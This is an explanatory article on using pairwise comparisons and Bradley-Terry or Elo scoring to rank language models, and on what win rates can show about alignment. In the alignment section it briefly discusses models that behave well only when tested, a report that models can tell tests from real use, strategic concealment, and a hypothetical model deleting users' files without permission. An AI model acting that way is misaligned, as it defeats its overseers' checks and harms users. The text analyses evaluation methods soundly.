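# What pairwise comparison of model outputs can and cannot measure about alignment

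## How pairwise comparison works and what it is asked to show

Pairwise comparison is a way to measure a quality that has no ready-made scale. A judge looks at two items and picks the one with more of the quality, and the wins and losses from many such judgments give a ranking. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a mathematical basis in 1927, and related methods now rank chess players and school essays. Since 2023, AI researchers have used it heavily to rank large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In this case the two items are outputs, usually answers to the same prompt, and the judge is a person or another language model, known as an LLM judge. Developers and journalists cite the resulting win rates and rankings as evidence that one model is better than another, and sometimes that it is better aligned with what people want. How well the results support these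 claims depends on how the comparisons were made and turned into a ranking.

### From a prompt to a rank

The best-known example is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types in any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform, the visitor can keep chatting until one model seems better, and then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast by people who already know the names do not count toward the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations in which a word such as "GPT" or "Anthropic" revealed a model's identity.

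Evaluators then pool the votes into a win rate. Suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times. A gets 450 votes and B gets 330, while 100 voters call a tie and 120 find both answers bad. If each of the 220 undecided votes counts as half a win for each model, A's win rate is (450 + 110) / 1,000, or 56%. If evaluators drop the undecided votes, it is 450 / 780, or about 58%. Both figures are reasonable, so a reader has to know which one a leaderboard uses.

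When many models are compared, their raw win rates aren't comparable, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. To address this, Chiang and colleagues first estimate a win matrix, a table of the probability that a voter picks one model over the other for every pair. The site shows some pairs more often than others because close match-ups need more votes to settle, so the calculation gives extra weight to votes on pairs that seldom come up. The Bradley-Terry model then gives each system a latent score such that the gap between two scores predicts how often one system beats the other. A model's rank is one plus the number of rivals whose scores are clearly higher, meaning that the bottom of the rival's confidence interval lies above the top of the model's own.

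The text leaderboard of Arena (2026) drew on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models on 22 November 2026, up from about 240,000 votes and some 50 models in January 2024. The leader in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, seven more than the model in second place. If the points follow the usual Elo convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, then a seven-point lead means winning about 51 comparisons in 100, so first place can rest on a preference too small for any single visitor to notice. The leader would win about 55 in 100 against the model in fifteenth place, 34 points back. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points behind, it would lose more than one comparison in five.

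In June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and over ten million users a month. The vote count covers the whole platform. The company's January total of 50 million votes, reported in LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, included votes on text, images, video, web development and search.

### Voting, automatic judging and training data

Public voting of this kind has spread from chat to more specialised work. *DSArena* (2026), which collects votes on complete data-science reports, lists Copilot Arena and SciArena as forerunners. Copilot Arena shows programmers paired code completions as they work, and SciArena shows voters paired long answers to scientific questions. The further the task moves from chat, the more voters have to check to cast an informed vote. A visitor can read two short replies in a minute, but a data-science report rests on data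 cleaning and modelling that the finished document may not show.

Human votes are slow to gather, so a second family of evaluations replaces the voter with an LLM judge and the crowd of opponents with one fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are the standard examples. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out the arithmetic for AlpacaEval. For each instruction in a fixed list, the judge model receives the instruction, the candidate's output and the baseline's output, with a label on each output. The evaluator reads off the probability that the judge model attaches to each label as its answer, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for the candidate. Xu and colleagues run every comparison in both orders and average the two. The candidate's win rate is then the mean over all N instructions:

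win rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

where pᵢ is the candidate's probability of winning on instruction i. The candidate never meets any model except the baseline, so its win rate is a statement about that one opponent, and Xu and colleagues found that the order of the models can change when the baseline does.

Automated pairwise comparison is attractive because it is cheap. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported that Arena-Hard had 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings at $20 per evaluation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after a correction for answer length.

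Comparisons also serve as training data. In the usual procedure, a developer shows people two answers, records which they choose, and trains a separate reward model to give the chosen answer the higher score. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn high scores. Developers can use pairs of critiques in the same way to train critics, which are models that point out faults in another output. The datasets vary a good deal in who did the judging. Chiang and colleagues compare one from Anthropic, with 338,704 conversations and 143 participants, with their own, which has 243,329 conversations and about 90,000 participants. Leaderboard votes can end up in training too. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that the company passes some of their feedback to developers, and in October 2026 Arena described training an image generator on five million of its votes, together with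 rewards for meeting explicit criteria. When comparisons are used for training, the next model learns from a judge's blind spots, so their effect goes beyond distorting a ranking.

### Why researchers took to comparing

Most tests of language models have an answer key, but an open-ended request, such as one for a cover letter or for advice about a quarrel, has none, and many different replies may be good. Someone has to judge the replies, and people find it easier to choose between two than to place either on a scale. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because they could not expect a large and changing crowd to apply the same grading rubric. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers a psychological explanation: people comparing two answers judge the difference between them with both in view, whereas people grading one answer rely on a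 standard they carry in mind, and such standards drift. The paper cites an online labour market where average feedback scores rose steeply over time with no matching rise in the quality of the work. These are not reasons to use comparison where a correct answer exists. NVIDIA, which offers developers a tool for running their own arenas, advises them to use something else when they have ground truth and a metric that measures it.

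### What alignment means, and what a vote can reach

The literature on leaderboards uses the word "alignment" freely, mostly to mean agreement with human preferences, which a win rate measures by definition. The sense that matters for judging win rates is the broader one used in AI safety, in which alignment is how far a system does what its users and developers intend, honestly and without unauthorized or harmful acts, whether or not anyone is checking.

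Comparing two outputs measures some of the properties in that definition better than others. Helpfulness is the easiest to measure, since the person who asked the question can usually tell which answer is more useful. Honesty is harder, because voters can reward a true answer over a false one only if they know or look up which is true. Refusal of harmful requests comes up only when someone makes such a request, and an automatic filter flagged just 3% of requests in the early Chatbot Arena data as unsafe. Staying within authority, meaning that a system takes only the actions its user has permitted, hardly arises in a chat window. It matters for agents, which run commands and edit files, and Arena now publishes a separate index for them.

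Behaviour when unobserved is the hardest property to assess by pairwise comparison, because comparing outputs means observing them. A system that behaved well only under test would still win votes like any other. There is some basis for this worry. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that models from late 2025 could, when prompted, reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use. In the same work, the institute looked for sabotage of safety research and found no instances.

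Other researchers categorise alignment differently. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) sorts 37 behaviours into six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction and shutdown) and scheming. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead classifies by cause, separating ordinary errors, such as a made-up fact, from strategic misalignment, in which a model conceals information or exploits a loophole because doing so advances a goal. A judge who sees only two answers cannot make this distinction, because a false statement looks the same whichever process produced it.

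*Pressure Reveals Character* tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and used factor analysis to identify a general alignment factor, meaning that models that did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others. If helpfulness also correlated with these behaviours, a single number from preference votes might measure much of alignment. But the factor came from scenarios that were built to provoke bad behaviour and scored individually rather than compared in pairs. Applying the result to win rates would require evidence that the models people prefer also score high on the factor.

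A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it would give the same result, and valid to the extent that the result reflects the property it is supposed to measure. A ranking based on nine million votes can be very reliable and still be a poor guide to honesty. Arena-Hard's 98.6% figure is evidence that its automatic judge is a valid substitute for Chatbot Arena's voters, and Chiang and colleagues found that those voters largely agreed with expert raters. Both checks compare one set of judges with another, so neither tests whether the winning model would stay within its permissions or behave the same when nobody is watching.

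### Preferred, good enough, or unacceptable

Readers of leaderboards tend to confuse three questions: whether judges prefer A to B, whether A is good enough for the purpose, and how often A does something unacceptable. A win rate measures only the first, and only for the prompts and judges used.

The data of Chen and colleagues show how much preference and adequacy can differ. Chen and colleagues model a voter who perceives the quality of each answer, q_A and q_B, and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" when the better answer falls below r, and otherwise picks the better one. A win rate depends on the gap between q_A and q_B. It doesn't measure where the answers stand relative to r, which determines whether anyone should be satisfied with them. In the example of A and B above, A's win rate would still have been 56% with 20 "both are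 bad" votes and 200 ties instead of 120 and 100.

To test whether voters' threshold for choosing "both are bad" moves, Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Fourteen pairs drew many votes in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat through 2024. The same voters grew harsher over time, so a change in who was voting does not fully explain the rise. Across the whole platform, a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, but the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end. These votes therefore don't provide a fixed standard either, and an evaluator needs one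 to find out whether A is good enough as models and judges change.

Unacceptable acts pose a different problem because they may be too rare to change a win rate much. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of ordinary comparisons, but deletes a user's files without permission in one of every thousand tasks and loses the comparison each time. Its overall win rate is 0.999 × 60%, or 59.94%. The deletions lower its Elo rating by less than half a point, while seven points separate first and second place on Arena's text leaderboard. If the judge sees only an answer that reads well and doesn't mention the deletions, A's rating doesn't fall at all. Counting deletions per thousand tasks would expose the problem, if someone ran enough tasks and checked the files.

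## Turning choices into scores with the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

Suppose a judge prefers A's outputs to B's in 70% of comparisons and B's to C's in 60%, and nobody has compared A with C. The same gap exists between any two candidates on AlpacaEval, which compares each candidate only with a baseline. To predict how A would do against C, an evaluator needs a rule for combining the two percentages. Adding the margins over 50% can produce impossible results. It gives a plausible 80% here, but it would combine 90% and 95% into 135%. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models avoid this by treating each percentage as the result of a difference between two latent scores. These differences can add up without limit, and a curve converts the total back into a percentage between 0 and 100.

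### Thurstone's noisy impressions

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that a judge who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions doesn't always pick the same one. Thurstone inferred that a sample produces an impression of quality that fluctuates from one look to the next. The most common impression is the sample's scale value, S, and the standard deviation of the impressions around it is its dispersion, σ. When comparing samples A and B, the judge picks whichever gives the higher impression on that occasion.

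The law follows in a few lines. If both impressions vary normally, so does the difference between them. Its mean is S_A − S_B, and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B, where r is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgment. A wins whenever the difference is above zero. Let x be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to A's share of wins on the normal curve, so that x is 0 for 50% and about 0.524 for 70%. Then

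S_A − S_B = x · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct." For a single judge, he defines it by spacing the items so that the judge's impressions follow a normal curve. For a group of judges, the normal curve is an assumption that could be wrong. Thurstone thought it was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features of the samples split the group. That exception matters when the judges are a crowd of anonymous voters.

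In this full form, the law always has more unknowns than equations if every pair has its own correlation. Even with one shared correlation, an evaluator needs at least five items. Thurstone therefore described a series of simplifications. One was to set r to zero, which assumes that the impression of one item does not influence the impression of the other. He saw two opposing reasons to doubt this assumption. A judge in a generous mood rates both samples higher, while a very fine sample makes its neighbour look worse. He expected this contrast effect to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting.

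The simplest version, Case V, also gives every item the same dispersion. With that dispersion as the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to

S_A − S_B = √2 · x ≈ 1.414x

In the running example, 70% corresponds to x = 0.524 and 60% to x = 0.253, so the gaps are 0.742 and 0.358. Their sum, 1.100, divided by 1.414 is 0.778, which the normal curve converts to a 78.2% chance that A beats C.

Equal dispersion is a strong assumption. When it fails, equal win rates can correspond to unequal gaps, as Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. He imagined three specimens whose dispersions grow by half at each step. Judges prefer the second to the first in 71% of comparisons, and the third to the second equally often, but the second gap is one and a half times as large as the first. Case V could make a similar error with language models. A model that does very well on some prompts and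 poorly on others has a wide dispersion, which pulls its win rates toward 50%, so Case V would underestimate the gap in quality between it and other models. Thurstone later gave a criterion, in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, for deciding when a set of data permits the assumption of equal dispersion.

### Bradley and Terry's odds

The Bradley-Terry model reaches nearly the same place through odds. Each system has a positive strength π, and

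P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Strengths of 3.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C fit the example. A beats B in 3.5 / 5 = 70% of comparisons, and B beats C in 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. The model predicts that A beats C in 3.5 / 4.5 = 77.8%. It is quicker to multiply the odds of A beating B by the odds of B beating C, which gives 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5 as the odds of A beating C. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out in 1929 for tournament results.

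Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. If θ is the natural logarithm of π, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

This has the same structure as Case V, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. The Elo scale, which chess made familiar, is the same quantity in other units:

Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning)

| Pair | A or B wins | Thurstone gap (Case V) | Log-odds gap | Elo gap |
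|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (observed) | 70% | 0.742 | 0.847 | 147 |
| B over C (observed) | 60% | 0.358 | 0.405 | 70 |
| A over C (predicted) | 78.2% by Thurstone, 77.8% by Bradley-Terry | 1.100 | 1.253 | 218 |

Anyone who wants to turn points back into win rates has to know which logarithm the scores use, and leaderboards don't always say. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, state Arena's model with natural logarithms and write that the site normally multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, a change they call purely cosmetic. The change doesn't alter any prediction, but multiplying natural-log scores by 400 would make the gap between A and B 339 points instead of 147, and a 400-point lead would then mean odds of 2.7 to one instead of ten to one.

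The choice between the two curves hardly matters for evenly matched systems. Even if the 70% and 60% were exact, telling 77.8% from 78.2% with reasonable confidence would take nearly 50,000 comparisons of A with C. The curves differ much more when one side nearly always wins. If A beat B in 99% of comparisons and B beat C in 99%, the odds of A beating C would be 9,801 to one under Bradley-Terry and about 600,000 to one under Thurstone. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, say that analysts usually prefer the logistic curve because it allows for more upsets, which fits real data better, and because it is easier to compute with.

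### Fitting the scores

Real data contain many pairs, and no set of scores will match all of them exactly. Analysts usually use maximum likelihood, which means picking the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons, the probability of that record is proportional to p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰, where p is A's chance of winning. This is largest at p = 0.7. For a whole leaderboard, the analyst multiplies these terms over all pairs and finds the scores that give the largest product. Pairs with more comparisons automatically have more influence on the scores.

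With only the A–B and B–C results, the fit reproduces both exactly. Suppose the evaluator now runs 100 comparisons of each pair, including A against C. The A–B and B–C results stay the same, but A beats C 70 times instead of the predicted 78. The best-fitting scores now imply win rates of 67% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 73% for A over C, each three points off the observed rate. The fit still matches each system's total wins, which are 140 for A, 90 for B and 70 for C. Readers who see only the scores can't detect the mismatch. Chance could easily produce errors of this size with 100 comparisons per pair. If the errors were as large with 10,000 per pair, chance could not explain them, and the evaluator would have reason to doubt that a single scale describes the judgments.

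Zermelo also gave a way to find the scores by hand. Every strength starts at 1. Each round replaces a system's strength with its total wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each opponent contributes the number of comparisons between the two systems divided by the sum of their current strengths. One round gives A, B and C strengths of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.7, so the odds of A beating C are 2.0. Further rounds move the odds to 2.4 and 2.6, and they settle at 2.7, which corresponds to the 73% probability above. Hunter (2004), in *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley-Terry models*, gave conditions under which procedures of this family converge to the one best solution. Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that Hunter's algorithm for the basic model is identical to Zermelo's. It also proposes a much faster rearrangement, which Ameli and colleagues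 used on Arena's votes.

The scores have a single best solution only if every pair of systems is connected, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. Suppose evaluators compare A, B and C with one another, and D and E only with each other. Adding 500 points to both D and E would not change the probability of any observed result, so the data can't determine whether D is better than A.

Comparisons must connect all the systems, and the results must also run in both directions. If A won all 100 comparisons with B and C, the likelihood would keep rising as A's score rose, and the best estimate would be infinite. However the systems are divided into two groups, each group must include a system that has beaten one in the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle cases that fail this condition with regularization, a penalty on large scores that guarantees a unique finite answer. *DSArena*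 also uses a regularized fit, with an added term for which report came first. Regularization will produce scores even for two groups that were never compared with each other, but the penalty alone then determines how the groups compare.

On large leaderboards, many pairs of models are never compared directly. In the Arena data from September 2024 that Ameli and colleagues analysed, judges had compared 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. For the other pairs, the models' relative scores depend on chains of intermediate opponents. Retiring models leaves fewer of these chains, because a retired model can't be compared with models added later. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena by researchers at Cohere and several universities, found that the site had retired many models without notifying their developers and that these removals made its rankings less reliable.

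### A scale with no zero and an elastic unit

Both models predict results from the differences between scores, so the data can determine only those differences. In the example, A, B and C could have Elo scores of 218, 70 and 0, or equally 1,218, 1,070 and 1,000. Both sets give identical predictions, so collecting more votes could not distinguish between them.

Analysts pick one version by convention. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) sets one system's score to zero, Bradley and Terry made the strengths add up to one, and Ameli and colleagues make the average score zero. Under the last convention, A scores about 122. If analysts add a system D that beats A in 70% of comparisons, the average rises and A's score falls to 54, although A's outputs have not changed.

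The scores, like the win rates they are computed from, measure only relative quality. If every system became worse by the same amount on the latent scale, the scores would not change. To give a point on the scale a meaning such as "acceptable", an evaluator needs anchors, which are items whose quality is known independently.

Developers often train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two answers' scores. A positive reward therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer is good.

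Ameli and colleagues prove that the uncertainty of an individual score is also undefined until someone chooses a convention. If C's score is fixed at zero, for example, its error bar vanishes and its uncertainty shifts to the other scores. The uncertainty of the difference between A's and C's scores doesn't depend on the convention, so it is better to report that.

The unit is also arbitrary, though less obviously. Thurstone measured distance in units of the judge's inconsistency, and Elo does so implicitly. If a second judge perceives the same average qualities as the first but has impressions that are twice as noisy, Thurstone's law predicts that this judge will prefer A to B in only about 60% of comparisons. The gap then shrinks from 147 Elo points to 73, even though A and B haven't changed. Doubling all the scores and dispersions in a Thurstone model leaves its predictions unchanged,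 so the votes alone can't distinguish a small difference perceived with little noise from a large one perceived with more.

For this reason, 100 points on a leaderboard with expert judges need not equal 100 points on one with casual voters, or on the same leaderboard after its prompts change. Comparing a model's lead in coding with its lead in creative writing also requires an argument that the judges were equally consistent in both. Otherwise, a smaller lead in honesty than in helpfulness might mean only that judges find honesty harder to assess.

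### What to do with ties

The formulas so far don't allow for draws, and Thurstone's law explicitly applies to experiments that forbid "equal" judgments. But human voters often call draws, which made up 20.4% of the 1,374,996 Arena votes in Ameli and colleagues' data.

Chiang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both sides, and this remains common. *Prompt Perturbation* does it when fitting Bradley-Terry, as does *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026). The alternative is to add a parameter for ties. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold. With ν ≥ 1 expressing the size of the threshold, their model gives

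P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B)

and the same with A and B exchanged. Whatever probability is left over goes to the tie. Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, instead gives the tie its own share, in proportion to the geometric mean of the strengths:

P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

Here ν can be any positive number, and a larger ν makes ties more likely. In both models, ties also become more likely as the strengths get closer.

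The same votes can give leads of different sizes, depending on how ties are treated. Suppose A's 70% against B came from 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a lead of 147 points. Fitting the Rao-Kupper model to this pair alone gives about 156. Davidson's model gives 191, as does discarding the ties, because in his model the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the strengths.

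When Ameli and colleagues fitted the original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to Arena's votes, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. A single value of ν cannot describe all pairs because some models tie with their opponents much more often than their scores would suggest. Ameli and colleagues therefore added a set of parameters for each model, which lets the tendency to tie vary between pairs. This reduced the errors on ties by up to two orders of magnitude on the data used for fitting.

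The gain is smaller on held-out data, which are a harder test. Ameli and colleagues fitted the models on 90% of the votes, then predicted the number of ties for each pair in the other 10%. Adding ten parameters per model cut the Rao-Kupper model's typical error from 67.4 ties to 32.1. With twenty, the error was 66.4, which suggests that the larger version had started fitting noise.

None of this changed the order of the models much. Ameli and colleagues ranked the 129 chatbots with 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. The Kendall correlation between any two of the rankings was at least 0.96, so they put at least 98% of pairs of chatbots in the same order. The top positions were especially stable, and most of the changes were lower down. The treatment of ties therefore matters for estimating how far one model is ahead of another, but much less for determining which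 is ahead.

All these methods assume that a tie is evidence of similar strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, almost any two systems will tie, however different they are on harder questions. The researchers went through three sets of arena votes in date order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Draws made up 30–40% of the results. Skipping the update after a draw improved the predictions under all four rating systems they tried, by 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley-Terry. Skipping the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the benefit didn't come just from using less data. These improvements are relative, and the absolute changes are small. For Bradley-Terry on votes about search systems, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

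Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two systems' ratings had almost no effect on how often they drew, except in the tenth of match-ups with the largest gaps, where draws were slightly rarer.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a much closer link between ties and similar strength. Across pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the share of ties correlated at −0.575 with the margin of victory. In close pairs, the median share of ties was 21.1%. The two results may be compatible, because averaging over hundreds of votes smooths out differences between prompts and leaves the difference between models, while Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the prompt can easily matter more than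 the models. If so, a tie carries some information about the models, but less than counting it as half a win for each side implies.

Easy prompts can distort score gaps considerably. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons on a set of prompts, and an evaluator adds an equal number of prompts so easy that the two always tie. If ties count as half a win, A's win rate drops to 60% and its lead falls from 147 points to 70. A safety evaluation could have this problem if many of its requests are so plainly harmful that every system refuses them. Two systems that behave very differently on subtler requests would then get similar scores.

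### One fit or running updates

People often call arena scores "Elo ratings", but the name covers a unit and also a procedure, and the two need separating. The procedure updates ratings after every result:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

After each comparison, the Elo system adds K × (result − expected result) to a model's rating. The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K, often 32, sets the size of the steps. The expected result is the win probability that the current ratings imply, so beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.

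Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, and A wins seven of ten comparisons. A finishes 43 points ahead if its wins all come first, and 127 points ahead if its losses do. Maximum likelihood uses all ten results at once, so it puts A 147 points ahead in either order.

Sequential updating makes sense in chess, where players change in strength and recent games should count for more, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change from one vote to the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a running score never converges, which lets it follow a changing population of matches, whereas a batch fit converges to the true scores if they exist. They used running scores for a project that ranks models together with the people trying to break them. Arena's main leaderboard switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, and its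 current software, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, fits the model in one batch. The scores still look like chess ratings because the site presents them in that range.

### Several algorithms on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the choice of procedure matters in practice by running four algorithms on two datasets. The algorithms were sequential Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko (a relative of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is), and a Markov chain in which imaginary walkers move from system to system with a preference for winners. The Chatbot Arena dataset had 244,978 comparisons across 57 models, distributed very unevenly, with between 954 and 30,416 per model. The SLAM dataset came from a controlled study of 11 models, with between 501 and 529 comparisons each.

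Daynauth and colleagues scored the algorithms in two ways. For the transitivity score, they found sets of three models in which A beat B by majority and B beat C by majority, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. For the prediction score, they fitted each algorithm on 75% of the data and compared the number of wins it predicted in the remaining 25% with the actual number. A prediction score of 1 is perfect.

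| Algorithm | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Sequential Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM data, the algorithms predicted equally well and produced similar rankings, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. A plain win rate also correlated at 0.91 or more with each of them, because every model had faced similar opponents. The low transitivity figures for SLAM are less worrying than they look, because its 2,858 comparisons average about 52 per pair, too few to be sure which model wins the majority in a close match-up.

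On the uneven Arena data, the rankings diverged. The correlation was still 0.94 between Bradley-Terry and Elo, but only 0.81 between Bradley-Terry and Glicko, and 0.74 between Elo and the Markov chain. This spread is far bigger than the one Ameli and colleagues found among their 30 variants, which were all maximum-likelihood fits to the full set of votes. The difference suggests that changing the kind of procedure affects a ranking more than changing the formula within a procedure.

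Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo, even though it predicted best on Arena, because its performance varied widely with the choice of K and its rankings were unstable. They twice averaged Elo results over 10,000 random orderings of the SLAM matches, and two models changed places between the two runs. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small datasets and for large balanced ones, and Glicko for large uneven ones.

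The case for Glicko rests on the claim that Bradley-Terry overrates new models with high win rates and few comparisons. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), a press article from the researchers' institution, repeats this claim. Trusting a short winning streak is risky, but the paper's main example doesn't illustrate this well. Bradley-Terry overestimated the strength of GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, so a shortage of data can't be the explanation. The error could instead mean that a single score per model doesn't capture how GPT-4 Turbo fared against different opponents, in which case more votes would not remove it.

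## Choosing the question, the judge and the format

The Bradley-Terry model turns any set of choices into scores, whatever question the judges were answering. What those scores measure depends on decisions the evaluator makes before voting starts: what question to ask, which prompts to use, who judges, what reference material the judges get, and whether to ask for a comparison at all.

### One question or several

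Researchers who use pairwise comparison in schools usually give judges one broad criterion. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) lists examples such as "the better writing" and the script with "the best conceptual understanding". Arena's question is at least as broad, and its voters can weigh accuracy, tone, length and safety however they like.

A broad question causes few problems when the properties it covers rise and fall together. When they conflict, the overall win rate depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose A beats B on 70% of ordinary requests but on only 30% of harmful ones, because A complies with them more often. If 3% of the prompts are harmful, the share a filter flagged in the early Chatbot Arena data, A's overall win rate is 68.8%. If half are harmful, it is 50%. In either case, the overall figure alone doesn't show that A does worse on harmful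 requests.

Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they brought ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

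The researchers then trained preference models to predict the workers' choices. A model trained mainly on one property did much worse than chance on the other, which can happen only if the reply that is better on one property is often worse on the other. For example, the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is a good plan, which is also harmful. Preference models trained on a mixture of the data learned to predict both kinds of choice, and larger models did better on both at once, so the conflict is manageable when the comparisons for each property are collected separately. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) also relied on separately collected comparisons.

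It also mattered whether workers were asked which reply was more harmful or which was less harmful. In red-teaming, they chose the more harmful reply and the conversation continued from it, so the conversations got steadily worse. These conversations covered bad behaviour thoroughly but were less suited to teaching good behaviour. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

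Workers were asked in a single question to pick the "more helpful and honest" reply, and their choices seem to have measured mostly helpfulness. The instructions said that "lying isn't helpful", but the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies that contained dead links. The preference models learned the same weakness. On a separate test, their most confident errors were all failures of honesty. In the worst one, the model scored a polished but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections far above a reply that admitted ignorance.

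*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent medical study, analysed 26,804 overall preferences from at least 736 clinicians, who also scored the same answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. A score of −1 or lower means a clinically meaningful failure. In 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians chose the answer they had rated less harmless only 4% of the time. But in another 42% they had rated the two answers equally harmless, so they must have chosen between them for other reasons.

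Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. That seems too strong for single votes, because when a clinician rated two answers differently on harmlessness, the preferred answer was the safer one about 93% of the time. The model ranking is more worrying. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures in the study, at 18.0%, while the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 7.2%. The models didn't all answer the same cases, so the gap is only a rough guide to which is more dangerous, but nobody could have inferred either failure rate from the preferences alone.

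Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' votes slightly better than their accuracy and harmlessness ratings did. Completeness is arguably part of a good medical answer, so the first group of features isn't entirely superficial. The two groups also overlap heavily, and clinicians who liked an answer may have rated it generously on everything.

Asking separate questions is useful mainly because an evaluator can report the verdict on each one. It helps less if the aim is just to predict an overall preference. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well LLM judges predict human preferences between pieces of code. Comparing the two answers criterion by criterion predicted the human choice 61.8% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points better than asking for one overall verdict. Scoring each answer separately on the criteria and combining the scores predicted it about 50% of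 the time.

### Prompts, judges and reference material

The choice of prompts determines which properties a comparison can reveal. In the clinicians' ratings, 89.9% of answers about heart traces failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 3.6% of answers about reproductive health. An evaluator could make the same models look safe or unsafe by changing the proportion of questions on each topic.

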